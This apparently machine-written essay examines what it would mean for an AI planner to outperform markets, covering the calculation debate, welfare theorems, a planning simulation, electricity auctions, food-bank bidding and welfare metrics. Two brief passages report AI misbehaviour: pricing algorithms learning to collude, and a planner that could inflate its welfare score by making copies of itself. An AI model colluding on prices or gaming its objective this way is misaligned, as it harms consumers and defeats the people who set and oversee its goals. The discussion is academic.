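# What it would mean for an AI planner to outperform markets

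## The claim and what it leaves unsaid

An AI planner is an AI system that directs production and allocation across an economy. It might set the quantities firms produce, set the prices at which they trade, or leave prices to the market and add taxes and subsidies. Economists have argued about central planning for more than a century, nearly always with human officials in mind. Machine learning has revived the argument, and people now often ask whether anyone should object, and whether anyone would, if an AI could run the economy better than markets do.

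In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines an AI called Max and asks whether it could take over the coordinating work of markets and do it better than markets or twentieth-century planners did. He grants Max unlimited computing power, so it can find the best plan for billions of people and at least as many goods if it is told precisely what to maximise. He does not grant it unlimited data, because facts about what people want and what firms can make are costly to collect, and collecting them may intrude on things people value.

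The rest of his imagined world is fairly ordinary. Goods are still scarce, so households have budgets and face prices. Fewer people work than today, but many still do, mostly in firms. Max has authority over production, and households still choose what to consume.

The computing assumption is generous, but it covers only the search for the best plan. It does not specify what would make one plan better than another.

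### What a planner would take over

Markets do several jobs at once. They allocate scarce goods. When a town has less timber than its builders and furniture makers want, the price rises until some buyers drop out or switch to another material. Markets also reward firms and workers. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make chairs keeps the savings until its rivals catch up, and a worker with a rare skill can ask for more pay.

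The market's job that matters most in this debate is passing on information. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained it with the example of tin. If a mine fails or someone discovers a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price goes up. Manufacturers then use less tin, makers of substitutes get more orders, and the adjustment spreads through the economy with hardly anyone involved needing to know what caused it.

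The same prices serve all these functions. The wage that attracts a welder to the shipyard is also the welder's income, so a planner who changes it to redirect labour also changes who can afford what.

Markets also do some of this badly. Prices leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, such as the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours. A firm without serious competitors can charge more than it otherwise could. Parson expects Max to gain most in these two areas, since it could add the cost of pollution to the price of fuel and remove the profits that come only from market power.

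### The calculation debate

The older dispute over whether a planner could do any of this is called the socialist calculation debate. It began in earnest with Ludwig von Mises's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Mises accepted that people in a socialist state could trade consumer goods among themselves. If smokers swap one cigar for five cigarettes, the ration office has to respect that rate, or the people who receive cigarettes lose out. But the community owns all the machines, land and raw materials, so nobody exchanges them and they never acquire a money price. A planner deciding whether to make pipes from copper or steel then has no common unit in which to compare the costs. Salerno, in *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, insists that Mises meant such planning would be literally impossible, not just inefficient.

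Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, answered in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises. A planning board announces a price for every input. Managers then choose the cheapest way to produce and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board raises the price of inputs in shortage and lowers the price of those in surplus. In theory, this works without private ownership of the machines.

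Hayek doubted that managers would follow such rules honestly, or that anyone could check. His deeper objection was about knowledge. An economy relies heavily on what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle this week or which ship is sailing half empty. Statistics lose this knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot must decide, using prices to learn whatever they need to know about the rest of the world. In his last reply, published posthumously in 1967, Lange argued that computers had made the problem easy. Parson thinks nobody could have settled the disagreement at the time, since each man was betting on the future of technology.

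Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reopened the question of whether a central planner could outperform markets. They argue that AI capable of all human cognitive work weakens Hayek's case for markets, because it turns local know-how into data that can be sent elsewhere and lets one decision-maker process far more of that data. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but executives at Walmart's headquarters may now be able to tell from the sales records.

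Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, each running an asset such as a café. Owning the café gives a manager more reason to put effort into it, because she keeps something if the partnership breaks down. As long as her knowledge of the neighbourhood cannot leave her head, the total value that everyone produces together is higher when she owns the café. Once AI can extract and transfer that knowledge, the comparison depends on how much coordination is worth. Central ownership certainly produces more if

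λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

where N is the number of managers, whom the model treats as alike, and K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which joint direction raises the return on effort, and α is the share of that return which a manager could earn alone. Take ten cafés and set α at one half. If headquarters can process two of them, coordination has to multiply returns about eight times to guarantee that centralisation wins. If it can process all ten, about 1.6 times is enough. AI raises K, and the bar falls.

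It is doubtful how far this carries over from a café chain to a country. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that AI could just as well give headquarters' expertise to the café owner, who might then do without headquarters. He also has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of the firm to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, and with good reason. A café chain buys flour and rents shops at prices set by an outside market. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside market to supply prices, which was the problem Mises originally raised.

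The fullest reply from Hayek's side is the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. One of its arguments concerns tacit knowledge, or skill that people cannot put into words, such as a bank manager's sense that something is wrong with a borrower. An AI could train on recordings of the manager's meetings, but somebody has to decide what to record, and that decision already takes the kind of judgment the AI was supposed to replace. This seems the weaker argument. The Cosmos Institute concedes that the philosopher Michael Polanyi put driving in the same category, and that cars now drive themselves. It answers that reading people's intentions is a different kind of task, which may be true, but machines have already learned one skill that was classed as tacit.

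The other argument, which is harder to answer, is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk and finds out. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although its own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it was on sale. More computing power would not have found that preference in the earlier data, because the data did not contain it. A planner could run experiments too, and Parson has Max nudge prices to encourage producers to try new things, so the argument applies mainly to a planner that only calculates.

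In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) also sides with Hayek, arguing that AI can simulate prices but that simulated prices do not arise from property, competition, profit and loss. Among further problems for AI planning, Zou lists the selection of the objective function, the formula a system is designed to maximise. Somebody would have to choose it even if every problem of knowledge were solved.

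### From working to outperforming

Nearly everyone in this debate was arguing about whether planning can work. The claim that a planner outperforms markets goes further and needs a standard of success, which the debate mostly took for granted. Mises said the basis on which the state shares out consumer goods was, for his purposes, "of more or less secondary importance." His argument did not depend on whether the neediest got most, the ablest got most, or everyone got the same. Hayek counted the system that makes fuller use of existing knowledge as the more efficient one, but two economies could use knowledge equally well for quite different ends.

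Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rank arrangements by joint surplus, the total value that headquarters and managers create. This measure suits a question about firms, but it leaves out who gets the surplus, which is a large omission when the "firm" is a society. The Cosmos Institute says that anyone proposing to give up the price system would need confidence that the replacement "would outperform markets". It does not say in what respect, apart from a passing mention of more efficient allocation.

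Lange is the exception. According to Kochanowicz, he claimed that his scheme had two advantages over a real market, a more equal distribution of income and steadier long-term investment. Both are proper criteria for judging how well an economy does, but people can easily disagree about them. A reader who sees nothing wrong with unequal incomes, for example, will not count the first as an advantage.

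A capable planner with the wrong aim can do more harm than an incapable one. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu recalls the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. The plan may even have done well if judged by the amount of grain collected.

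Market economies have let people leave many trade-offs vague. No one has to write down how much a pensioner's heating counts against a commuter's petrol, because no one decides it. Parson observes that an ambitious AI planner needs such trade-offs made explicit. He thinks Max's effect on human welfare "could go either way", and he complains that writers on both sides tend to decide the answer in advance.

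### Why the question matters for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually value. One approach has the system infer those values by watching what people do and asking them about it. Parson borrows a version of this approach from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Parson's version, each person has an AI assistant that learns what that person's welfare consists in and passes the economically relevant information to Max.

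Such a system would notice that many people trade, start businesses and defend markets when politicians attack them. It couldn't tell from this behaviour alone whether people value markets instrumentally, for the goods and incomes they deliver, or intrinsically, for their own sake, perhaps because they think people ought to be free to make their own bargains. Similarly, someone might drive to work because the bus is slow or because they like driving. An observer couldn't tell which until the bus got faster, when people who drove only because it was slow would switch and those who like driving might not.

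Many people probably have both kinds of reason. Parson gives both when he explains why Max should leave consumption alone. He dislikes being told what to consume, and he thinks the freedom to choose matters in itself. He also finds that people who choose for him often get it wrong, and that Max would need to watch free choices to learn what people want. A better planner could avoid the mistakes, but Parson would still dislike being told what to consume. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that people may want a human judge to pass sentence even where an AI could decide as well, but their measure of surplus does not include that preference.

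Asking people whether they would accept a planner that did better than the market can separate the two attitudes only if the question says what the planner is better at and the person answering cares about that. Someone who cares only about results ought to say yes, so a refusal looks like a sign of intrinsic valuing. But a woman who values markets purely for the growth they bring will turn down a planner that is "better" in the sense of fairer, with slower growth. The system would then wrongly record her as attached to markets for their own sake.

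### Six choices

An invented economy of three households illustrates the gap in the claim. The figures are each household's yearly consumption in thousands.

| | Market | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest household | 20 | 30 |
| Middle household | 40 | 45 |
| Richest household | 120 | 90 |
| Yearly growth in consumption | 2.0% | 1.8% |

People could accept these figures, have no doubt that the planner can deliver them, and still disagree about which economy does better, because the figures do not include a metric, that is, a complete rule for ranking two economies.

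Anyone making the claim first has to specify the baseline, which is the market arrangement that the planner has to beat. The market column might describe an economy with hardly any taxes, or one with a welfare state and strict pollution laws, and a planner that beats one may lose to the other. They also have to specify who counts. The table lists three households and leaves out foreigners who trade with them and children not yet born.

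Consumption is also only a proxy for what people want. A metric might use what the households choose now or what they would choose with better information, but in both cases the economy they grew up in may have shaped their tastes. The time span matters because the two columns grow at different rates, and a difference of 0.2 percentage points is barely noticeable after one year but accumulates over fifty.

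Judging fairness requires deciding whether the gap between 20 and 120 is bad in itself or matters only through its effect on how well the poorest household lives. The criteria may also conflict, so somebody has to set weights that specify how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. Parson suggests reducing these judgments to four numbers and letting a legislature, or a jury of randomly chosen citizens, set them.

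## Choosing which market and which planner to compare

The market column in the three-household example could describe several different economies. It could represent the ideal competitive market of economics textbooks, a real market with monopolies and pollution, or a real market plus the taxes, benefits and regulations that rich countries add. It could also represent a future market in which shoppers and firms use AI as good as the planner's.

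### The ideal market

The ideal market is a hard opponent because of a result called the first welfare theorem. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, and an economy is Pareto efficient if no such change is possible. According to the theorem, whenever an ideal competitive market is in equilibrium, the outcome is Pareto efficient. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave the modern proofs in the early 1950s. The theorem needs demanding conditions:

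- Every good that anyone cares about has a market. This includes goods for future delivery and goods that change hands only if some event happens, such as a payment next March if the harvest fails.
- No buyer or seller is large enough to affect prices.
- There are no externalities.
- Buyers and sellers are equally well informed about what they trade.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

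The proof is short. Suppose a planner could make one household better off without making any other worse off. At market prices, that household's new basket of goods must cost more than its income, because otherwise it would have bought the basket already. Every other household's new basket must cost at least its income. If one cost less, the household could have bought it and spent the change on something extra. Adding up all the households gives

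cost of all the new baskets > total income of all households

But total income equals the value of everything the households own plus the firms' profits, and the firms have already picked the most profitable production plans at these prices. Nothing the economy can produce is worth more than total income, so it cannot produce the new baskets. Extra computing power makes no difference, because the argument covers every possible plan, including plans nobody could find.

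Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, though. An economy in which one household owns nearly everything can be efficient, since helping the others would mean taking something from that household. The planner in the three-household example gives 10 more to the poorest household and 5 more to the middle one, but takes 30 from the richest. Neither the planner's outcome nor the market's is a Pareto improvement on the other, so someone who counts only Pareto improvements can't say that either economy outperforms the other.

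### Markets as they are

No real economy meets the theorem's conditions. Nobody can buy insurance against choosing the wrong career, and the seller of a used car usually knows more about it than the buyer. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) concluded that in economies with such gaps, taxes or subsidies that make a Pareto improvement "almost always exist". Their planner faces the same missing markets as everyone else and has no information that private parties lack.

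Fire insurance illustrates how such a planner could still help. An insurer can't watch whether its customers are careful with candles, so it charges careful and careless households the same premium. A household that buys a smoke alarm lowers the general premium by next to nothing, so it ignores that benefit when deciding whether to buy one. If most households bought alarms, there would be fewer fires and premiums would fall for everyone. A small subsidy for alarms only slightly distorts what people buy, and the saving on premiums can easily exceed the loss from that distortion. In the ideal market, a price change like this would only move money between buyers and sellers, but here there is a net gain because fewer houses burn down.

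This result leaves an AI planner some room to improve on real markets, though perhaps not much. It doesn't show how large the gains are, or that any government would choose the right taxes. Greenwald and Stiglitz did suggest that simple tests on observable data could indicate whether a particular tax would help. Human officials can run those tests too, so anyone arguing for an AI planner has to explain why it would do this better than a competent finance ministry.

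Showing that markets fall short of an ideal does not show that a planner would do better. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized economists who find a gap between a real institution and an ideal one, then conclude that the government should step in without asking whether any real government would close the gap. He called this the nirvana approach and wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. His warning applies to both sides of the planning debate. Defenders of markets make the same mistake when they compare the ideal markets of the first welfare theorem with the real Soviet economy. Parson runs a similar risk, because he gives Max unlimited computing power and then compares it with markets as they are today.

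### Taxes and AI on the market's side

Governments already try to correct many of the faults that a planner would correct, so the result can depend on which market the planner is compared with. Suppose the market column in the three-household example shows incomes before any redistribution. A government could tax the richest household 30, leaving it with the 90 it has under the planner. Raising the other two households to the planner's 30 and 45 takes only 15, so the taxed market would match the planner even if half the revenue were lost to administration and reduced effort. If less than half is lost, the government can make at least one household better off than under the planner and none worse off.

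This assumes that the tax doesn't pull growth below the planner's 1.8% a year. By the second welfare theorem, redistribution in the ideal economy need not be wasteful, but real taxes are. The verdict also changes if the 20, 40 and 120 are what households have after the best redistribution a government can manage, because the planner then offers the poorest household something that no tax system could.

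Comparing an AI planner with today's markets is also unfair because only the planner has the new technology. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider markets in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, buy and sell on people's behalf. An agent that checks every shop's prices removes much of the work of shopping around. Hadfield and Koh think this brings real markets closer to the ideal one.

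They also see ways agents could make markets worse. An agent may misjudge what its owner wants and buy the wrong things. If many agents make the same mistake, prices no longer reflect what people want, and producers respond to the wrong signals. Prices would still reflect what people want if each buyer were small and the mistakes were independent and averaged out. That wouldn't happen if, say, most agents favoured one company's marketplace.

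Collusion is another danger. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing became available there in 2017. They also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which people can't reliably tell useful machines from machines that mostly copy themselves. The self-copying machines take over, and human consumption falls to zero even though prices are free to adjust.

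AI could therefore make the market baseline stronger or weaker, and it is too early to say which. Either way, a planner built in 2035 will have to compete with the markets of that year.

### Parson's three planners

"The planner" is just as vague as "the market" until someone specifies what it controls. Parson describes three versions of Max.

Quantity Max works like an old-fashioned central planner. It tells each firm which inputs it will receive and when, and how much it must produce. With unlimited computing power, all the quantities match up. But managers know things about their firms that Max doesn't, so they can cut quality, skim off inputs or mistreat workers as long as Max can't detect it. Economists call this an agency problem, where one party acts for another but has its own interests and private information. Better computers don't remove this problem. Max could dictate more of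 what happens inside each firm, but then there would be little reason to have human managers.

Price Max sets the price of everything that firms buy and sell, and lets firms decide what to do at those prices. This is close to Lange's scheme, except that Lange's planners left consumer goods and wages to the market. Managers keep at least part of the profit, so they gain by finding cheaper suppliers or making better products. But to set prices at which supply equals demand, Max needs data on what resources exist, what firms can make from them and what people want. Parson thinks sensors and company records may now supply enough data on production. He admits that his assumption about getting firms to report honestly is open to dispute. Max would also have to suppress black markets, since some traders would prefer other prices. Where a market already works well, Max would only reproduce the price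 the market would have reached by itself.

Pigovian Max is named after Arthur Pigou, the economist who proposed taxing externalities. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy before they commit. Shoppers would see something like a sales tax that varies by transaction and is sometimes a subsidy, perhaps for health care. Parson suggests that relatively few goods, such as fossil fuels, water and fertiliser, may account for most of the harm that needs correcting. Max would limit monopoly profits much as regulators limit what a water company can earn.

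Parson prefers this third version. It gets prices from ordinary trading, so it needs less information about the details of each transaction, and people stay free to make their own bargains. It can still correct the market failures, which are where a planner has the best chance of improving on markets.

The information may not be entirely free, however. Traders who know that Max will adjust the price may bargain less carefully, or rig the price that Max starts from. Two people may never start a negotiation that a subsidy would have made worthwhile. If the seller knows about a defect and the buyer doesn't, the price they agree on is already unreliable. Parson accepts that Max might sometimes have to calculate prices independently to check market prices, which would reduce the advantage over Price Max.

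It is debatable whether Pigovian Max replaces the market at all. An opinion piece on the website Human Progress, which first appeared in the Wall Street Journal in July 2025, treats Max as part of a plan to replace the function of prices. Like Zou, it objects that simulated prices can't do what real ones do. This is a serious objection to Price Max, but it mostly doesn't apply to Pigovian Max, which starts from real prices. The piece also objects that entrepreneurs who expect opaque rules or expropriation may invest less or leave, and that politicians who influence prices would distort the data the AI relies on. This objection applies better to Pigovian Max.

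Governments already tax petrol and subsidise schools, so Pigovian Max should be compared with the same market under the best taxes that human officials can design. If it were compared with an economy that had no such policies and did better, the improvement might come from the taxes rather than the AI. How far Max replaces the market depends on the size of its price corrections, which Parson leaves open. If it adjusts the price of fuel and a few other goods, it does the work of a tax office unusually well, but if it adjusts most prices by large amounts, it mainly determines what people pay, whatever they first agreed on.

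### A simulation that the planner won

A simulation can place a planner and a market in the same invented economy, which avoids comparing the theory of one with the history of the other. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports one such test, using simulated economies that each have 150 sectors, ten regions, 140 firms and seven groups of people with different needs.

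The planner works from an input-output table, which lists how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other good. Steelworks need electricity, for example, and power stations need steel. Call the table A, the list of goods that people want d, and total output x. Total output has to cover what industry uses up as well as what people want:

x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹ d

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number one. The planner sees demand with an average error of about 3%. It solves this equation, limits each sector to its capacity and gives priority to essential goods.

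Two simulated markets compete with the planner. Over ten rounds, firms in the ordinary market supply more when they expect higher margins, and prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. The "meta-market" adjusts prices more smoothly and receives more extra supply (22% of demand instead of 10%), which is meant to represent hedging against shortages.

A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss:

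- unmet demand for essential goods
- unmet demand overall
- inequality between groups
- poor quality
- corruption
- rights violations
- logistics failures
- missed innovation
- environmental damage
- price volatility
- administrative cost

The program multiplies each loss by a weight and adds them up, using 25 randomly drawn sets of weights. A lower total is better.

| Average loss | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
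|---|---|---|---|
| Ten main economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five held-out economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 further economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner beat the meta-market in each of the main and held-out economies under all 25 sets of weights. Fernández Salguero also had the program search for combinations of problems, such as cyberattacks, corruption and broken transport links, that would make the planner lose, but it found none. The planner came closest to losing in an economy short of production capacity, where it scored 0.237 against the meta-market's 0.318. The search tried only eighteen steps per economy, so it could easily have missed a combination that would make the planner lose.

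The planner's victory is suspiciously complete, and the paper explains where much of it comes from. The program assigns the 140 firms to sectors at random, and no firm can later enter a sector that has none, as one probably would in a real market. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors, or about 41%, have no firm. Random assignment would leave about 59 sectors empty on average, because the chance that all 140 firms miss a given sector is (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39%. The planner, however, sets a production target for every sector.

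The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero before scoring begins. Rights violations and unmet essential demand are weighted heavily, so the planner gets a perfect mark on one of these items whatever it does. Many people object to central planning because they expect it to violate rights, and the simulation can't test that objection.

Only the planner uses the production network. The simulated firms make steel without buying any electricity. This helps the markets in one way, because their firms never run out of inputs, but only the planner can anticipate how demand in one sector creates demand in another. The scoring is also biased, because it compares the planner's total output with what consumers want, although some of the steel in that total has already gone into other products.

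The planner also receives a summary of hidden local conditions, the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought would not reach the centre. It gives priority to essential goods, which matches one of the losses the program uses to score it. In a simulated fuel crisis, 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78% in the ordinary market. A market economy with strategic reserves or emergency purchasing might have done far better, but the simulation doesn't include one. Fernández Salguero attributes the result to the priority rule, not to planning as such.

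He concludes that the benchmark "does not establish the empirical superiority of planning". But the program handled the core equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, which is some evidence that the size of the calculation is a weak objection to planning, at least for a fixed table of known goods.

### Power plants

Evidence from real institutions is narrower but more convincing. Electricity grids have to match supply and demand at every moment, so someone has to decide which power plants run. In the United States, local operators traditionally decided this for their own areas, using engineers' estimates of what each plant cost to run. From 1999, many areas switched to auctions in which generators bid to supply power. Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, measured how the switch affected costs.

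Cicala assembled hourly data for 1999 to 2012 on 98 areas, 60 of which adopted auctions. Those 60 switched abruptly, on 15 separate dates, so he could compare the change in costs in areas that had just switched with the change over the same period in areas that hadn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between areas and shocks that affect all of them equally. He also controlled for differences in demand and fuel costs.

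Trade between areas complicates the measurement because an area that imports more electricity appears to save money, while the area that generates it appears to become more expensive. Cicala dealt with this by ranking the plants in each area by running cost. He then measured the savings from trade separately from the extra cost of using expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle. If a plant that costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run increases its output so that a $100 plant in another area can cut back, the trade saves $50 per megawatt-hour.

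After the switch, the cost of using uneconomical plants fell by 16% and the gains from trade rose by 55%. Overall, production costs fell by about 5%. These figures already include the losses from market power in the auctions, because a company that shuts a cheap plant to push up the price forces a more expensive one to run. The direction of these changes is more certain than their exact size. In an earlier working paper with nearly the same title, Cicala (2017) put the rise in gains from trade at only 20%.

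The metric was the running cost of meeting a given demand with existing plants over the first two years of an auction. This was mostly the cost of fuel, plus the price of sulphur and nitrogen oxide permits in areas that had markets for them. It excluded household bills and investment in new plants. By this measure, switching from gas to cheaper coal would normally count as an improvement, regardless of the effect on the climate.

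These auctions also involve much central direction. An independent operator takes control of an area's transmission lines, collects the bids, and works out which plants can run without overloading a line. Private contracts between two companies had been poorly suited to this because flows in opposite directions along a line offset each other. A sale that is impossible by itself may become possible alongside another, but someone has to notice that the two work together. The auctions were more centralised in this respect than the system they replaced, but the operator learned about costs from bids.

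### Food banks

The charity Feeding America distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005, it allocated the food using a queue. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes the queue and the bidding system he helped design to replace it.

Feeding America kept food banks in a queue, and a bank moved up if it had received little food relative to the number of poor people in its area. The charity offered each truckload to the bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept. A refused load still counted against the bank's position. The charity made little distinction between kinds of food, and it knew little about what the banks received from other donors, who supplied about three-quarters of their food. It once offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them.

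Under the new system, food banks bid for truckloads twice a day in an invented currency called shares. Feeding America hands out the shares according to need, so a bank can't outbid others by raising more money. Smaller banks can borrow shares, and any bank can team up with others to bid for part of a truckload. A bank can also earn shares by taking food nobody else wants. Each night, Feeding America redistributes the shares banks spent that day.

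The head office learned from the bids that banks would pay as much for a pound of cereal as for 49 pounds of fresh produce, largely because most of them already had plenty of produce. Well-supplied banks bought small amounts of what they lacked or saved their shares, which left more for the others. Prendergast estimates that the food-poor banks received 66% more of the cheaper foods than under the queue, and 10% more of the expensive ones.

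Prendergast later estimated in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022) that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Collecting food from closer by saved another $16 million. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, but the whole network switched over in 2005, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the bidding. The economist Altmann, using his own model of how food banks bid, puts the welfare gain at 17.1%. The system was still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

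The metric here is the food's value to the food banks, measured by their bids. A bank's bids may differ from what its clients would choose. Prendergast found that small banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones with little loss in nutrition, which is somewhat reassuring.

Prendergast warns against seeing the change as "a victory for markets per se". Feeding America still decides centrally how much each food bank can spend, and the bidding determines only which food goes where. If food banks had bid with their own dollars, the ones with the richest donors could have outbid the others for cereal.

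The planner that lost was also badly informed. Prendergast considered a better central system that used the information Feeding America had, and found that it still did far worse than bidding. An AI with live data from every warehouse would be a stronger competitor. Its data would have included Idaho's potatoes, but it would still have had to estimate how much produce a food bank would give up for a pound of cereal.

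### A checklist for a fair comparison

Anyone who hears that an AI planner has outperformed the market could ask:

1. Which market was it, and what taxes, benefits and regulations did it have?
2. Did the planner set quantities, prices or taxes?
3. Did both sides have the same production methods, the same physical limits and equally good AI?
4. How did each side get its information, and did the comparison include the cost of collecting it?
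5. Could both sides use the same policies, such as emergency reserves of essential goods?
6. Could both sides fail on every item in the metric?
7. What did the metric leave out, and how many years did it cover?

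## Measuring total welfare

Even a fair comparison needs a standard, and the oldest one in economics is total welfare. Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians held that one arrangement is better than another if it makes people better off in total. Calculating this total requires deciding what to add up, whom to include and how much each person counts. In the three-household example, each of these decisions can change which arrangement has the higher total.

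### What to add up

Money is the simplest thing to add up. Together, the households consume 180 thousand a year under the market and 165 thousand under the planner, so the market does better by 15 thousand. Comparisons of national income work in much the same way, and they leave out anything without a price, such as clean air or free evenings.

Economists fill some of these gaps with willingness to pay, the most someone would give up to get something. If a household would pay 2,000 a year for cleaner air, a planner that cleans the air adds that amount to the total. But willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Suppose a smelly factory has to go in one of two neighbourhoods. Residents of the rich neighbourhood would pay 900,000 to keep it away and residents of the poor one 300,000, although the smell would bother them all equally. A planner that maximised willingness to pay would build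 it in the poor neighbourhood. Feeding America largely avoided this problem because it gave the neediest food banks the most to bid with.

Another option is to add up utility, a number for how well off each person is. An extra thousand a year matters more to someone living on 20 thousand than to someone living on 120, so utility should rise more slowly as consumption grows. A common choice is the logarithm of consumption, under which a 10% rise adds the same amount of utility for everyone. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the comparison is easy to check:

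- Market: 20 × 40 × 120 = 96,000
- Planner: 30 × 45 × 90 = 121,500

The planner now wins, with exactly the same consumption figures.

Researchers can also ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of assuming a formula. The UK Treasury adopted a version of this in 2021, valuing one extra point of satisfaction for one person for one year at about £13,000. In surveys, satisfaction often rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so this measure would probably favour the planner too. It also captures things that consumption misses, such as loneliness or losing a job. But two equally satisfied people may give different scores, and people can get used to bad conditions, or the economy they live in can shape what they want.

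### Whom to include

The example lists households, but welfare belongs to the people in them. Suppose the richest household is a couple and the other two are single people. If each person counts once, the richest household's logarithm enters the sum twice, and the market scores higher, 11,520,000 to 10,935,000. The couple shares its consumption, but this lowers both economies' scores equally, so the result doesn't change.

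In *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government tells officials assessing spending proposals to adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children before judging who gains most. It also tells them to count only the welfare of UK residents.

Americans have debated that last restriction. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, received 4,498 public comments when it revised its guidance on weighing costs and benefits. In its response, OMB (2023) kept US citizens and residents as the usual focus but listed situations in which an agency might include foreigners living abroad. For example, an agency might count the worldwide harm from pollution if doing so could persuade other countries to cut theirs. Most of the listed reasons depend on benefits to Americans, so a foreigner's welfare usually doesn't count for its own sake.

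The restriction matters if the planner affects trade. A fourth household, abroad, might live on 10 thousand a year and grow the coffee that the other three drink. If the planner lowers the price of coffee enough to cut this household's income by more than about 2.1 thousand, the sum of logarithms across all four households is higher under the market. A planner could then outperform the market for everyone the government counts while lowering the total that includes the household abroad.

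A planner may also change how many people there are, for instance by making it cheaper to raise children. Total welfare goes up when someone with a good life is born, even if nobody else gains, but average welfare may fall. Somebody also has to choose a discount rate for the welfare of people born later.

AI systems might conceivably belong in the total as well. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, revises the first welfare theorem for economies in which artificial systems act with varying degrees of independence. His model sorts them into four categories:

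- tools, which have no welfare
- delegates, which choose on someone else's behalf
- agents, which count because they direct their own economic activity
- welfare subjects, which count because they can, for example, feel

Only the last two enter the comparison alongside humans. A system can be a very capable trader and still be left out of the comparison. Perrier points out that an outcome can be efficient under one assignment of status and inefficient under another, though he doesn't claim that any current AI is conscious or has welfare.

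In a companion paper on the second welfare theorem, Perrier notes that AI systems may also copy, merge or split themselves. If a thousand copies of one program count as a thousand individuals, their interests could outweigh those of the three households, and a planner able to run copies could improve its score by making more of them. Whoever sets the metric would have to decide how to count copies before the planner starts work.

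### Robbins and the compensation test

All these totals set one person's gain against another's loss. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins denied that science can do this. An observer can see that Ann prefers bread to cheese, and how much cheese she would give up for a loaf, but nothing she does reveals whether she enjoys her bread more than Ben enjoys his. Robbins later told the story of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's method of adding up people's happiness because he thought himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but he didn't think he could refute it scientifically.

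If Robbins was right, economists can safely recommend only Pareto improvements, and almost no real policy is one. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way around this problem, using the example of Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which were tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but reduced landlords' rents. Kaldor argued that if the winners could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off, economists could say that repeal made the country more productive. He left politicians to decide whether anyone should actually pay the landlords. John Hicks added a variant the same year, under which a change passes if the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give it up. The general approach, known as the Kaldor–Hicks test, underlies most cost-benefit analysis.

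Moving from the market to the planner fails this test. The two poorer households gain 15 between them and the richest loses 30, so the winners can't fully compensate the loser. The opposite move passes, because the richest household gains 30 and could pay the others the 15 they lose. If it did pay, the households would have 30, 45 and 105, which is a Pareto improvement on the planner's outcome. But the test doesn't require payment, so the poorest household may end up with 20 instead of 30.

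In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can approve a change and then approve reversing it. Suppose bread and cheese come only in whole pieces. Ann prefers a loaf to a cheese, Ben prefers a cheese to a loaf, and both would rather have one of each than two of the same.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| Planner | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |

Ben gains and Ann loses when the planner replaces the market. But the planner passes the test, because Ben could give Ann one of his cheeses. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she likes better than two loaves, and he would still have the one cheese he started with.

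In the reverse move, from the planner to the market, Ann gains and Ben loses, but Ann could give Ben a loaf. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would still have her one loaf. This move also passes the test, so each economy counts as an improvement on the other.

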